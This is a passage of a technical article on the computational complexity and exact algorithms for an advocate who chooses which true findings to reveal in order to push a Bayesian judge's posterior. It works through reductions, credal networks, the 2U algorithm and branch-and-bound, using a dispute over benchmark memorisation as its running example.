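The link between M and H also limits how much evidence about memorisation can change the odds of H. Even proof that the model had memorised the test would multiply those odds by only 0.8/0.1 = 8. An advocate with a hundred word-for-word completions would still need a finding from outside the branch to exceed that limit.

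With n nodes and a budget of k, the algorithm needs at most about n × k² steps. Its messages resemble those in a standard method for updating probabilities, which Pearl introduced for trees in 1982, according to *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013). The formula also gives a second proof of fixed directions, without using the published theorem. Revealing a high finding raises its λ to infinity, and every message between it and H then rises or stays the same.

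The advocate's task is easier than the similar problem of choosing what to observe before knowing the results. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, solve that problem for chains of variables, such as temperature readings over time. Their algorithm also builds its answer from shorter pieces, and it needs about n³/6 evaluations for each unit of budget. But the chooser has to average over all possible results, and Krause and Guestrin prove that calculating this average is intractable in general, even if the observations are independent given the hypothesis. With that independence, an advocate who already knows the results can just rank them.

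### Where fixed directions fail

The proof relied on variables with two values, and it no longer holds if a variable has three. In the earlier example with three possible records on fresh questions, the true record is a small drop, which alone raises the posterior from 0.200 to 0.333. Suppose a news story reports a large drop, and such a story has probability 0.9 after a large drop and 0.1 otherwise. The story alone raises the posterior to 0.472. If the advocate then reveals the exact record, the posterior falls to 0.333. The same finding can therefore raise or lower the posterior, depending on whether the story is already known, because a small drop is the middle value.

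A common effect with two causes can also break it, even if every variable has only two values. In the original dispute, H and G both cause J, the jump in the score. Suppose the judge cannot see the score, but there are two conflicting reports. The developer announced a jump, a report with probability 0.8 if the score jumped and 0.2 if it did not. An outside rerun found no jump, a result with probability 0.2 if the score jumped and 0.8 if it did not. T is still the finding that scores rose on other tests.

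| Report shown | Posterior without T | Posterior with T |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement | 0.314 | 0.247 |
| The outside rerun | 0.098 | 0.130 |

After the announcement, T lowers the posterior by explaining the jump away, but after the rerun it raises the posterior. The absence of a jump normally counts against H, but if the model is better in general, that absence is equally unlikely with or without H. T therefore weakens what the judge inferred about H from the score. Henrion and Druzdzel's inequality for competing causes holds when there is a jump. It reverses when there is none, because the left side is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

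Relabelling cannot fix this, because T would need one label for the announcement and the opposite label for the rerun. The network is still a polytree, meaning that at most one path joins any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Two-valued polytrees therefore need a different exact method.

Loops cause a related problem. If A, B and C are each negatively linked to the other two, relabelling any one of them reverses two links, so at least one negative link always remains. Physicists call such a loop frustrated. *Random-field p-spin glass model on regular random graphs* (2011) notes that trees contain no frustration, which is why relabelling always works there. *Separating Field–Camp Alignment from Structural Balance in a Frustrated Random-Field Ising Model* (2026) gives Harary's result that, in any network, relabelling can make every link positive if and only if no loop has an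 odd number of negative links.

Some networks with loops meet that condition, and the directions then stay fixed if the variables interact only in pairs. *Total positivity in exponential families with application to binary variables* (Lauritzen, Uhler and Zwiernik, 2019) shows that a model of two-valued variables with only pairwise interactions is MTP2 exactly when none of those interactions is negative. This result usually doesn't cover a common effect, because its table involves three variables at once. MTP2 is also rare among distributions with no special structure. When Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 random distributions of three two-valued variables, 2,195 were MTP2 as they stood, and with four variables none were.

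Checking an arbitrary network for fixed directions can be as hard as the search it was meant to avoid. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) finds that verifying closely related properties is computationally hard in general and offers an approximate algorithm. A faster check passes plus and minus signs from node to node. According to *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013), it visits each node at most twice and marks a node with a question mark if the signs conflict. The signs hold only for the evidence already entered, so a plus sign for T after the outside rerun can't be used to predict T's effect after the announcement.

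## Why the general problem is hard

Independent findings and two-valued trees allow shortcuts, but there is almost certainly no fast method that finds the highest posterior in every network. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades without success. The number of selections doubles with each added finding, and calculating the posterior for just one selection can require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of states of affairs.

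### Searching and counting

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer.

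The standard example is SAT. The input is a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but n variables have 2^n settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete. Nobody knows whether P = NP, but most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ.

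Counting solutions seems to be harder than finding one. MAJSAT is the problem of deciding whether more than half of all settings make a formula true, and finding one such setting doesn't prove that most settings do. MAJSAT is complete for the class PP, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. In *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*, de Campos (2010) notes that deciding whether a single posterior exceeds a threshold is PP-hard in general networks, although it takes polynomial time on polytrees.

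E-MAJSAT combines the two. The solver chooses the values of some variables, and the rest are left to chance. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) explains that the solver must search through exponentially many candidates and also solve a MAJSAT problem to test each one. E-MAJSAT is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a machine can solve by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of another machine that decides majority questions. NP^PP contains both NP and PP, and researchers believe it is larger than either.

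### A proof for the advocate's problem

An advocate also has to search and to count. The task is easier to compare with E-MAJSAT when stated as a yes-or-no question with a threshold q: is there a selection S of the true findings with P(H | e_S) > q? An analyst who could answer this quickly could also find the highest posterior by repeated halving, asking first about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. Twenty questions would determine it to within a millionth. The same method finds the lowest posterior if "H is false" replaces H.

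The problem belongs to NP^PP because a single majority question is enough to check a guessed selection S. Imagine a program that draws a complete state of affairs at random from the network and then answers as follows:

- If the state disagrees with any finding in S, it answers yes with probability 1/2.
- If the state agrees with them all and H is true, it answers yes with probability 1 − q/2.
- If the state agrees with them all and H is false, it answers yes with probability (1 − q)/2.

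The total probability of a yes is 1/2 + 1/2 × [P(H and e_S) − q × P(e_S)], which is more than 1/2 exactly when P(H | e_S) is above q.

To prove that the problem is also as hard as anything in NP^PP, we need a way to turn every E-MAJSAT question into a question about an advocate. The reductions worked out below adapt known ones. The first borrows from Park and Darwiche and from Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. Take a formula with n choice variables and m chance variables, and build this network:

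1. Each choice variable becomes a finding X_i with no parents. Its prior probability of being true is 2^-(m+2)/n, but it is in fact true.
2. Each chance variable becomes a hidden fair coin Y_j.
3. Each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula becomes a node whose probability table is the truth table of that operator. The last of these nodes, the output of the whole formula, is H.

If the advocate shows X_i, the judge knows that variable i is 1. If the advocate hides it, the judge relies on the tiny prior probability that variable i is 1 and is almost sure that it is 0. The advocate can therefore make the judge assume any setting of the choice variables by revealing only true findings.

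The word "almost" needs checking, because a bare majority can be very slim. The chance that at least one hidden finding is true is at most n × 2^-(m+2)/n = 2^-(m+2). The posterior on H therefore differs by at most 2^-(m+2) from the share of coin outcomes that make the formula true. There are 2^m equally likely outcomes, so a share above one half is at least 1/2 + 2^-m. With the threshold at q = 1/2 + 2^-(m+1), the margins are

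highest posterior if a good setting exists: at least 1/2 + 3 × 2^-(m+2)

threshold q: 1/2 + 2 × 2^-(m+2)

highest posterior if no good setting exists: at most 1/2 + 2^-(m+2)

The advocate's question therefore always has the same answer as the E-MAJSAT question. The probabilities are tiny, but they take few digits to write, so the network's description is not much longer than the formula. The advocate's problem is NP^PP-complete.

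For a small example of the network, let the formula be "x₁ and not x₂, and at least one of y₁ and y₂". With two findings and two coins, each finding has a prior of 1/32 and q is 0.625. The posterior on H is 0.023 if the advocate shows nothing, 0.727 with X₁ alone, and 0 with X₂ alone or with both. Of the four selections, only X₁ alone passes the threshold.

The problem is hard even without extreme priors. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a problem that they use as a step in a longer proof. All the variables are fair coins, and the question is whether fixing some of the first k at their true values brings the probability of a formula above 1/2. This is the advocate's problem for a network of fair coins, so their proof that it is NP^PP-hard shows that the general problem is too. They give each choice variable two copies, one with the true value 0 and the other with the true value 1, and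 showing a copy sets the variable to that copy's value. Showing both copies makes the formula's probability exactly 1/2, which is not above the threshold.

Letting a second advocate reply does not make the problem any easier in general, since the second advocate may have nothing to show.

### Why approximation does not rescue the search

The problem remains hard even if a little error is tolerated. That proof does not establish this, because its margins shrink as the formula grows, but a simpler version of the network does. This version has no coins, so the formula contains only choice variables, and each of the n findings has a prior of 1/(4n).

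If some setting makes the formula true, the advocate can show the findings that are 1 in that setting and hide the rest. The chance that at least one hidden finding is true is at most n × 1/(4n) = 1/4, so the posterior on H is at least 3/4. If no setting makes the formula true, H is impossible and the posterior is 0 whatever the advocate shows. The highest posterior is therefore either 0 or at least 3/4, and deciding which is the same as solving SAT.

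Unless P = NP, no fast method can always come within 0.37 of the highest posterior, because such a method would distinguish the two cases. Smaller priors bring the upper value as close to 1 as desired, so under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee any fixed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The assumption also rules out a fast method that always comes within a fixed factor of the right answer. Requiring H to always be possible makes little difference, because adding a second cause of H with probability 2^-n raises the lower value from 0 to 2^-n and leaves the gap almost as wide.

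The width of the reachable interval is just as hard to estimate. An analyst can check directly whether the formula is true when every variable is 0. Suppose it is false. Then if the advocate reveals nothing, the posterior is at most 1/4. The width is either 0, meaning the advocate has no influence, or at least 1/2, which is a great deal of influence. No fast method can reliably distinguish these two cases unless there is also a fast method for SAT.

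The posterior for any one selection in these networks is easy to estimate by simulation. The analyst sets the revealed findings to true, draws the hidden ones at random, checks whether H holds, and repeats. Wäldchen and colleagues use a standard bound on sampling error to show that 2 ln 3/γ² draws can distinguish a probability of at least δ from one below δ − γ, with at most a one-in-three chance of a mistake. For γ = 0.1 that means 220 draws, however many findings there are, and repeating the test makes a mistake as unlikely as desired. Ignoring small differences in this way lowers the complexity of their problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of questions a randomised algorithm can answer quickly with a small chance of error. Simulation removes most of the difficulty of counting, but the analyst must still search through the possible selections.

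Simulation is this easy only because the findings have no parents. If a finding is an effect of other variables, the analyst has to discard every draw that doesn't match it. A detailed record may have a probability of one in a billion, in which case the analyst discards almost every draw.

Where single posteriors are easy to calculate, anyone who holds a selection with a high posterior can quickly prove that the highest posterior is at least that high. In general, no comparably short proof is available that no other selection does better. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that results of this kind concern the worst case, and that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. The proofs exclude a fast method guaranteed to work for every network, but a real dispute may well have a structure that makes it easy.

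### Three rival hypotheses

Findings that are independent given the hypothesis are the easiest case, but only when the hypothesis has two values. When it has three, finding the best selection of such findings is NP-hard.

Suppose exactly one of the hypotheses A, B and C is true, and the advocate argues for B. Each finding i has probability 1 under A, 1/a_i under B and 1/a_i² under C, where a_i is a whole number. Showing it therefore favours A over B by a factor of a_i, and B over C by the same factor. The advocate wants enough evidence to make C improbable, but not so much that A becomes probable instead.

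If the numbers attached to the findings shown multiply to p, the likelihoods of the three hypotheses are 1, 1/p and 1/p². Choose a target T and give A, B and C prior probabilities in the proportion 1 : 2T : T². The posterior on B is then

(2T/p) / (1 + 2T/p + T²/p²) = 2Tp / (T + p)²

This equals 1/2 when p = T. For every other p it is lower, because (T + p)² exceeds 4Tp by (T − p)². An advocate can therefore bring B to 1/2 only by choosing findings whose numbers multiply to exactly T.

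With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 15, the priors are 1/256 for A, 30/256 for B and 225/256 for C. Some of the sixteen selections give these results:

| Findings shown | Product | Posterior on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.117 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.434 |
| 3 and 7 | 21 | 0.486 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | 0.4994 |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 0.5000 |
| All four | 210 | 0.124 |

Revealing every finding leaves B about as probable as revealing none, while a well-chosen pair makes B as probable as its two rivals combined. An advocate who always added the most helpful next finding would start with finding 7, add finding 2 and then stop at 0.4994, because either remaining finding would lower the posterior. To reach the maximum from there, the advocate would have to replace both findings.

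SUBSET PRODUCT is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to a given target. According to *Phylogenetic Network Diversity Parameterized by Reticulation Number and Beyond* (2024), Garey and Johnson stated that it was NP-hard without a full proof, crediting a private communication from Yao. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025) sets out a short proof that starts from another NP-hard problem, that of picking triples from a given list so that they cover every item in a set exactly once. The proof assigns each item its own prime number, replaces each triple with the product of its three primes, and sets the target to the product of all the primes. For six items with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the target is 30,030. The triples {2, 3, 5} and {7, 11, 13} become 30 and 1,001, which multiply to the target. A whole number has only one factorisation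 into primes, so a selection reaches the target only if it covers each item exactly once.

The problem is hard only when the numbers are large. *Efficient reductions and algorithms for variants of Subset Sum* (2021) describes a method, due to Bellman, whose running time is proportional to the number of items times the target. The method is fast for a target of 15 but impractical for one as large as the product of the first thirty primes, which has 47 digits.

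The construction with A and C on either side of B has a precedent in *Longest Common Subsequence on Weighted Sequences* (2019), which also reduces from SUBSET PRODUCT by requiring one product to be both at least and at most the target.

This example is a tree-shaped network in which a hidden variable with the values A, B and C is the parent of every finding and of H, the proposition that B is true. Each posterior can be calculated quickly, so the problem is in NP and is NP-complete even on trees with only one three-valued variable.

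The hardness here is milder than in the SAT network. The second-best selection falls short by only 0.0006, and in general the closest selection that misses one half is about 1/(8T²) below it. The proof shows that finding the exact maximum is hard, but it does not rule out good approximations. For a related problem, de Campos proves that approximation to any chosen accuracy takes polynomial time if the variables have a limited number of values and the network is close enough to a tree.

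### What other choosers choose

That related problem is marginal MAP, the problem of finding the most probable combination of values for certain variables, given some evidence and averaging over everything else. For example, an engineer might ask which combination of working and broken parts best accounts for a machine's behaviour. The engineer has to choose the unknown values themselves, while an advocate already knows the values and chooses which to show. The tiny priors in the NP^PP proof overcome this difference by giving the choice to show a finding the same effect as setting a variable to 1.

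Park and Darwiche prove that marginal MAP is NP^PP-complete, even when there is no evidence, every variable has two values and every probability in the tables is close to 1/2. On polytrees it is NP-complete, and de Campos shows that it remains hard on two-valued polytrees in which no node has more than two parents. The hardness results for these restricted cases do not automatically carry over to the advocate's problem, because marginal MAP maximises the probability of the chosen values themselves, while the advocate maximises the posterior on a separate proposition.

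Park and Darwiche also show that if the solver has to choose only a few values, listing all the combinations is feasible and counting is the only remaining difficulty. A small fixed limit on how many findings an advocate may show has the same effect. An advocate with a hundred findings who may show at most three has 166,751 selections to compare, which is manageable if each posterior is easy to calculate.

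A doctor deciding which tests to order faces a different problem from the advocate's, because the doctor does not yet know the results. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best set of observations in advance is NP^PP-complete even on polytrees. By contrast, the advocate's problem on a polytree is in NP, because the posterior for any selection can be calculated in polynomial time. Krause and Guestrin's proof gives each choice variable two possible tests, one that can confirm it is true and one that can confirm it is false. The reward requires certainty about whether the number of true variables is odd or even, which forces the doctor to use exactly one test for each choice variable.

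The choice is even harder if one fixed set of observations has to work in every case. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies which inputs an engineer can remove from a decision system. In one version of the problem, the engineer must keep a limited set of inputs such that, whatever their values, a single action is best after averaging over the removed inputs. This version is complete for NP^(NP^PP), a class that contains NP^PP, even when there are only two actions and the inputs are independent fair coins.

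A definite choice can still be wrong. Simas gives the example of a vehicle with two hazard sensors, which should brake if both read 0 and steer if only the second reads 1. Without the second sensor, when the first reads 0, braking scores 2 on average and steering scores 1. The vehicle therefore brakes in both situations, even though it should steer in one of them. An advocate who withholds a finding can likewise lead a judge to a clear verdict that the full record would overturn.

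### The honest advocate's search

An honest advocate with unlimited time can show every finding. When time is limited, even an honest advocate has to search for a short selection that makes the judge nearly as confident of the right answer as the full record would.

Researchers who explain AI systems' decisions have studied this problem in detail. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a bank's program that approves a loan. Guaranteeing the approval might require six facts about the applicant, including income, debts and length of employment. Income and debts alone might make approval 98% probable. The shorter explanation is more useful, since studies of human reasoning suggest people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

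Wäldchen and colleagues consider a program with yes-or-no inputs. They ask whether one can fix at most k of the actual inputs, randomise the rest, and still get the same output with probability at least δ. This problem is NP^PP-complete whenever 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. In a debate, the output is the right answer to the question, the fixed inputs are the facts shown, and the judge treats every hidden input as a fair coin.

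Finding a case that is close to the shortest possible is also hard. With d facts in total, showing all of them gives a case at most d times as long as the shortest. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0, unless P = NP. This holds even if the case only has to reach a probability somewhat lower than δ.

Their proof again starts from SAT and builds the tiny priors out of fair coins. Take a formula with ten variables and let δ be 0.9. Each variable becomes seven inputs and counts as 1 only if all seven are 1, so a hidden variable is 1 with probability 1/128. The program outputs yes if the formula is true or if 7,002 further inputs are all 1. All the inputs are in fact 1, so yes is the right answer. If some setting makes the formula true, at most 70 facts can raise the judge's probability for yes above 0.9. If no setting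 does, even 7,000 facts leave it at 1/4 or lower. An honest advocate therefore cannot tell whether a short case exists without solving the formula.

Short explanations can be hard to find even for simpler systems. Koriche and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, and that approximating it well is as hard for these trees as for neural networks. The main positive result they know of is for systems that add up weighted inputs, where a relaxed version of the problem has a polynomial-time approximation. They also prove that the problem stays NP^PP-hard for neural networks when the explanation gives each fact a weight instead of just listing the facts.

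Without a budget, only the slanted advocate has to search for a good selection of findings, so a hard network offers some protection against slanting. A tight budget removes much of the honest advocate's advantage, because the honest advocate also has to search and may fail to find a good selection.

### The judge's own calculation

So far the judge has computed every posterior without effort. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) examines whether a judge with limited computing power could do so. The judge sees a signal, such as a company's accounts, and must choose an action. The judge has a program describing the process that produced the signal, but no table of likelihoods.

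Liu proves that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time method always picks the best action, except in the trivial case where one action is best whatever the truth. The result applies to a judge who has to decide for or against H, because the best decision depends on the truth. The proof uses two beliefs that call for different actions, and a signal that puts the correct posterior on the line between them, at a point that depends on the share of settings that make a formula true. A judge who always acted correctly would therefore be solving MAJSAT. The proof needs only two possible signals, so the problem is hard even without a large body of evidence.

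The problem can remain hard even if the judge accepts a rough answer. If the judge must do reasonably well after every possible signal, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a better result than ignoring the signal and always taking the same action, unless P = NP. Liu obtains a similar result for average performance under a stronger assumption, which the security of some encryption systems also depends on. Sampling works if the number of possible signals is limited and the judge accepts a small chance of failure. The judge runs the process many times for each hypothesis and counts how often each signal appears. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of possible signals.

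These are worst-case results too, and a judge with a small or tree-like network can update exactly. In a large, densely connected network, a judge can only approximate, and the verdict may fall outside the reachable interval. Liu raises the possibility that a sender could deliberately make information hard to interpret, but does not settle when this would work. An advocate might then choose true findings because the judge will misjudge what they imply, and the reachable interval does not account for this tactic.

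## Exact methods for general networks

No fast method handles every network, but an analyst only has to solve one at a time, and several exact methods work on networks of realistic size. The simplest lists every selection of findings the advocate could reveal.

### Listing every selection

If each posterior takes a thousandth of a second to calculate, 20 findings take about 17 minutes and 30 take 12 days. Most of that work is repetition, and a table avoids it. The analyst starts with the probability, if H is false, of every pattern of matches and mismatches with the true values. For J and T in the benchmark dispute, the table is:

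| | T matches | T does not match |
|---|---|---|
| J matches | 0.230 | 0.110 |
| J does not match | 0.150 | 0.510 |

A judge who has not seen T must allow for both columns, so the analyst adds the left column to the right one. The right column then holds the probabilities with T withheld, 0.340 and 0.660. Next, the analyst adds the top row to the bottom row to do the same for J. The four entries are now 0.230 with J and T both revealed, 0.340 with only J, 0.380 with only T and 1 with neither. A second table, for the case where H is true, gives the other probabilities that Bayes' rule needs.

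With n findings, each table takes n × 2^(n−1) additions. For 25 findings, the two tables hold about 34 million numbers each and take less than a billion additions in total, which a computer can do in seconds. The tables fill about 17 gigabytes for 30 findings and about 17,600 gigabytes for 40. Enumeration is therefore practical up to about 25 findings on an ordinary computer and 30 on a large one. These limits apply to each independent group, not to the whole network. The analyst must also be able to fill in the starting table, which can be infeasible if many hidden variables depend on one another.

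### Turning the choice into an unknown probability

A credal network is a Bayesian network in which some probabilities are given only as ranges. Existing algorithms find the lowest and highest posterior over all the values in those ranges. The advocate's problem can be rewritten in this form, so the same algorithms apply to it.

Take a finding X with true value e. Add a new yes-or-no node D, the report, with an arrow from X to D, and treat D as observed to be true. Its probability table is:

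P(D true | X = e) = 1

P(D true | X ≠ e) = t, where t can be anything from 0 to 1

Setting t = 0 reveals the value of X to the judge, because the report could only have come from X = e. Setting t = 1 withholds it, because the report would be certain whatever the value of X. Values between 0 and 1 would represent a partly reliable report, which the advocate is not allowed to make.

Allowing these intermediate values does not change the answer. Hold every other report fixed and vary t for one finding. The posterior has the form

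P(H | all reports) = (A + Bt) / (C + Dt)

Here A is the probability that H is true, X = e and the other reports occur, and B is the same with X ≠ e. C and D are the corresponding probabilities without requiring H to be true, and C is never zero because the true values have a positive probability. The slope of this fraction has the sign of BC − AD, which does not involve t. The posterior therefore only rises, only falls or stays the same as t goes from 0 to 1, so it reaches its maximum at one of the two ends. Moving each finding in turn to its better end never lowers the posterior, and after n moves every finding is either revealed or withheld. The same argument works for the minimum.

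da Rocha and Cozman (2002), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, prove a more general version for any observed node without children. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*, use a very similar construction for a different purpose. They attach an observed node with a range of likelihoods to represent evidence of uncertain reliability, such as a knee test whose error rates come from a trial of only 40 patients.

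Findings with more than two values need an extra step, because if each false value had its own t, the advocate could rule out some false values and leave others open. Such coarse reports, described earlier, can move the posterior further than exact disclosure or silence can.

To exclude coarse reports, the analyst adds a root node with the values "reveal" and "withhold" and an arrow to D. The report is certain if X = e or the root is "withhold", and impossible otherwise. The probability of "withhold" can be anything from 0 to 1, and this single probability now serves as t for every false value. In *Generalized Loopy 2U*, Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues use similar control nodes, with unconstrained probabilities, to select among the distributions that a credal network permits.

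The translation into a credal network cannot represent a budget on the number of reveals, because a credal network lets each probability vary independently of the others. The algorithm has to enforce the budget instead.

### The 2U algorithm for two-valued polytrees

When every variable has two values and the network is a polytree, an algorithm called 2U finds both extremes quickly. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), in *2U*, derived it by adapting Pearl's method of passing messages between nodes. Removing any arrow from a polytree splits it into two separate parts, so the advocate's choices on one side do not restrict the choices on the other. Everything one side implies for the other fits into a single number:

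- Along an arrow, from parent to child, the message is the probability that the parent is true, given the findings shown on its side.
- Against an arrow, from child to parent, the message is the likelihood ratio of the findings shown on the child's side.

Each message is an interval instead of a number because the advocate has not yet chosen what to show. The upward message has the same formula as on trees, (aλ + 1 − a) / (bλ + 1 − b). Here λ is the likelihood ratio of everything shown at the child and below it, and a and b are the probabilities that the child is true when this parent is true and when it is false. On a polytree the child may have other parents, so a and b are averages that depend on the messages from those parents. When one input rises and the others stay fixed, the message moves in only one direction, so its lowest and highest values can be found by trying every combination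 of interval endpoints.

In the benchmark dispute, the messages flow towards H as follows:

1. T sends G a likelihood ratio of 1 if the advocate withholds it and 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the advocate shows it, so the interval is [1, 4].
2. G has prior odds of 3/7. Multiplying them by 1 and by 4 and converting back into probabilities gives J the interval [0.3, 0.632].
3. J sends H a ratio of 1 if withheld. If shown, it sends 0.9/(0.1 + 0.8g), where g is the probability of G. This is 2.647 at g = 0.3 and 1.487 at g = 0.632, so the interval is [1, 2.647].
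4. R sends H the interval [1, 6], and W sends [0.25, 1].
5. The highest product is 2.647 × 6 × 1 = 15.88 and the lowest is 1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. With prior odds of 1/4, the posteriors are 0.799 and 0.059.

These match the extremes found by listing all sixteen selections. The analyst can recover the selections that produce them by recording which end of each interval gave each extreme and tracing those choices back.

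The algorithm also handles findings whose effect changes direction, so nobody has to decide in advance whether such a finding favours H. In the example where the judge could not see the score, T lowered the posterior after the developer's announcement and raised it after the outside rerun. The announcement multiplies the odds of J by 4 and the rerun divides them by 4, so λ at J ranges from 0.25 to 4. Combining the endpoints of this range with those of G's interval gives ratios of 1.83, 1.31, 0.44 and 0.60. The highest and lowest ratios give posteriors of 0.314 and 0.098, both with T withheld.

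Fagiuoli and Zaffalon show that the running time is proportional to the size of the network if the number of parents per node is limited. Each extra parent doubles the number of combinations of ends to try, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of parents, as *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) notes. This growth is rarely the main obstacle, since each extra parent also doubles the size of the node's probability table.

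The same reasoning extends to budgets and to some networks with loops. With a budget on reveals, the analyst keeps a separate interval for each number of reveals in a branch and tries every way of dividing the reveals among branches, as on a tree. A network with a few loops can be manageable if it splits into pieces joined like a polytree at single two-valued variables. The analyst treats each looped piece as one large node and tries every combination of endpoints for its incoming intervals, which is 32 combinations for five intervals.

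The restriction to two values is harder to relax. A belief about a three-valued variable takes two numbers to describe, and the pairs an advocate can produce can include many extreme ones, rather than just the two ends of an interval. The number of extreme pairs can multiply each time branches meet.

### Which complexity results carry over

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) classifies credal networks by how hard the extremes are to compute. The middle column below assumes strong independence, meaning that each extreme case within the ranges is an ordinary Bayesian network with the same arrows. The entries for general polytrees and unrestricted networks follow Antonucci and colleagues. The right-hand column gives the difficulty of the advocate's problem, based on the proofs already described.

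| Network | Credal network | Advocate's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Polytree of two-valued variables, few parents per node | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Chain of hidden states, each with a finding attached, where H concerns the last state | Polynomial | NP-complete with three-valued states |
| Tree of three-valued variables | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Polytree with more than two values | NP-complete | NP-complete |
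| Any network | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Hardness does not automatically carry over from one column to the other, even though the columns look alike. A credal network may have ranges anywhere, but the translation produces only one special kind of range. For example, Marchetti and Antonucci's proof that uncertain evidence makes polytrees NP-hard replaces the probability of a fair coin with one that can be anywhere from 0 to 1. An advocate who knows that the coin landed heads can leave the probability of heads at 1/2 or raise it to 1, but has no true finding that would lower it to 0. A separate proof, from SUBSET PRODUCT, shows that the advocate's problem on polytrees is hard.

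Easy cases carry over only if the translated network still has the required form. Each report node has two values and a single parent, a finding, so a two-valued polytree is still a two-valued polytree after translation. The chain of hidden states is easy in Mauá and colleagues' result because the unknown probabilities at each attached node can take a different value for each hidden state. The translation loses this property. A reveal-or-withhold decision must be the same in every state, because the advocate cannot show the judge a finding only in the states where it helps. This requirement is enough to make the problem NP-complete.

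### Removing the division

Outside the easy cases, much of the difficulty comes from the posterior being a fraction, with the selection affecting both top and bottom. A procedure known as Dinkelbach's algorithm replaces the fraction with a series of simpler problems. For a trial value q, define

F(S) = (1 − q) × P(H, e_S) − q × P(not H, e_S)

This equals P(e_S) × (P(H | e_S) − q), so it is positive exactly when selection S gives a posterior above q. The method has three steps:

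1. Set q to the posterior of any selection, such as the prior.
2. Find the selection with the largest F.
3. If that largest value is 0, stop, because no selection exceeds q. Otherwise set q to the posterior of the selection found and go back to step 2.

Every round except the last raises q, so no selection can win twice and the method must stop. In the benchmark dispute it takes three rounds:

| Round | q | Best selection | F | Its posterior |
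|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | J | 0.0896 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.398 | J, R | 0.0542 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.799 | J, R | 0 | 0.799 |

J wins the first round even though R alone gives a higher posterior (0.600 against 0.398 for J alone). This is because F multiplies the gain in the posterior by the probability of the evidence, and J was more than twice as probable as R in advance. The winning selection never becomes more probable from one round to the next. To find the lowest posterior, the analyst applies the same steps to "not H".

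Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2004), in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments*, use the same general principle for credal networks, reducing a fractional problem to a sequence of problems without fractions. Step 2 is still a search over all selections and can be NP^PP-hard, but the objective is now a sum over states of affairs, which is much easier to bound than a ratio.

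Small rounding errors matter because F can be tiny even when the posterior is far from its maximum. If a solver guarantees only that no selection has F above ε, the highest posterior could exceed q by as much as ε/P(e), where P(e) is the probability of the full record. In the dispute, P(e) is 0.023, so setting ε to 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.044. If the full record has a probability of one in a billion, ε must be far smaller than a billionth.

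### Branch and bound

Branch and bound speeds up the search by discarding many selections at once. The analyst marks the findings one at a time as shown or withheld. After each decision, the analyst calculates an upper bound on F over all possible choices for the remaining findings. If that bound is no higher than the best value found so far, the analyst can skip all of those choices.

The upper bound comes from letting the advocate choose a separate selection for each value of the hidden variables. A real selection has to be fixed without regard to those values, so the result is at least as good for the advocate as that of any real selection. It is also often much easier to calculate.

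In the simplest version, the undecided choices may depend on H itself. F adds a term for the case where H is true and subtracts a term for the case where it is false. Showing nothing more keeps the added term as large as possible, and showing everything makes the subtracted term as small as possible. If A is the set of findings already chosen for showing and U is the set of undecided ones, then

F ≤ (1 − q) × P(H, e_A) − q × P(not H, e_A and e_U)

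This takes only two probability calculations, however many findings are undecided. Setting the right side to zero and solving for q gives an upper bound on the posterior itself:

P(H, e_A) / (P(H, e_A) + P(not H, e_A and e_U))

Suppose that the analyst in the benchmark dispute has already found the selection J and R, with a posterior of 0.799, and wants to know whether anything is better. Settling W, then R, then T gives:

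| Settled so far | Upper bound | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| W shown | 0.731 | Discard 8 selections |
| W withheld | 0.916 | Continue |
| W and R withheld | 0.521 | Discard 4 selections |
| W withheld, R shown | 0.867 | Continue |
| W withheld, R and T shown | 0.713 | Discard 2 selections |
| W and T withheld, R shown | 0.815 | Continue |

Only two selections remain, R alone at 0.600 and J and R together at 0.799, so the pair is optimal. The order matters because starting with J would have ruled out no selections at the first step, where the bounds are 0.924 with J shown and 0.892 with J withheld.

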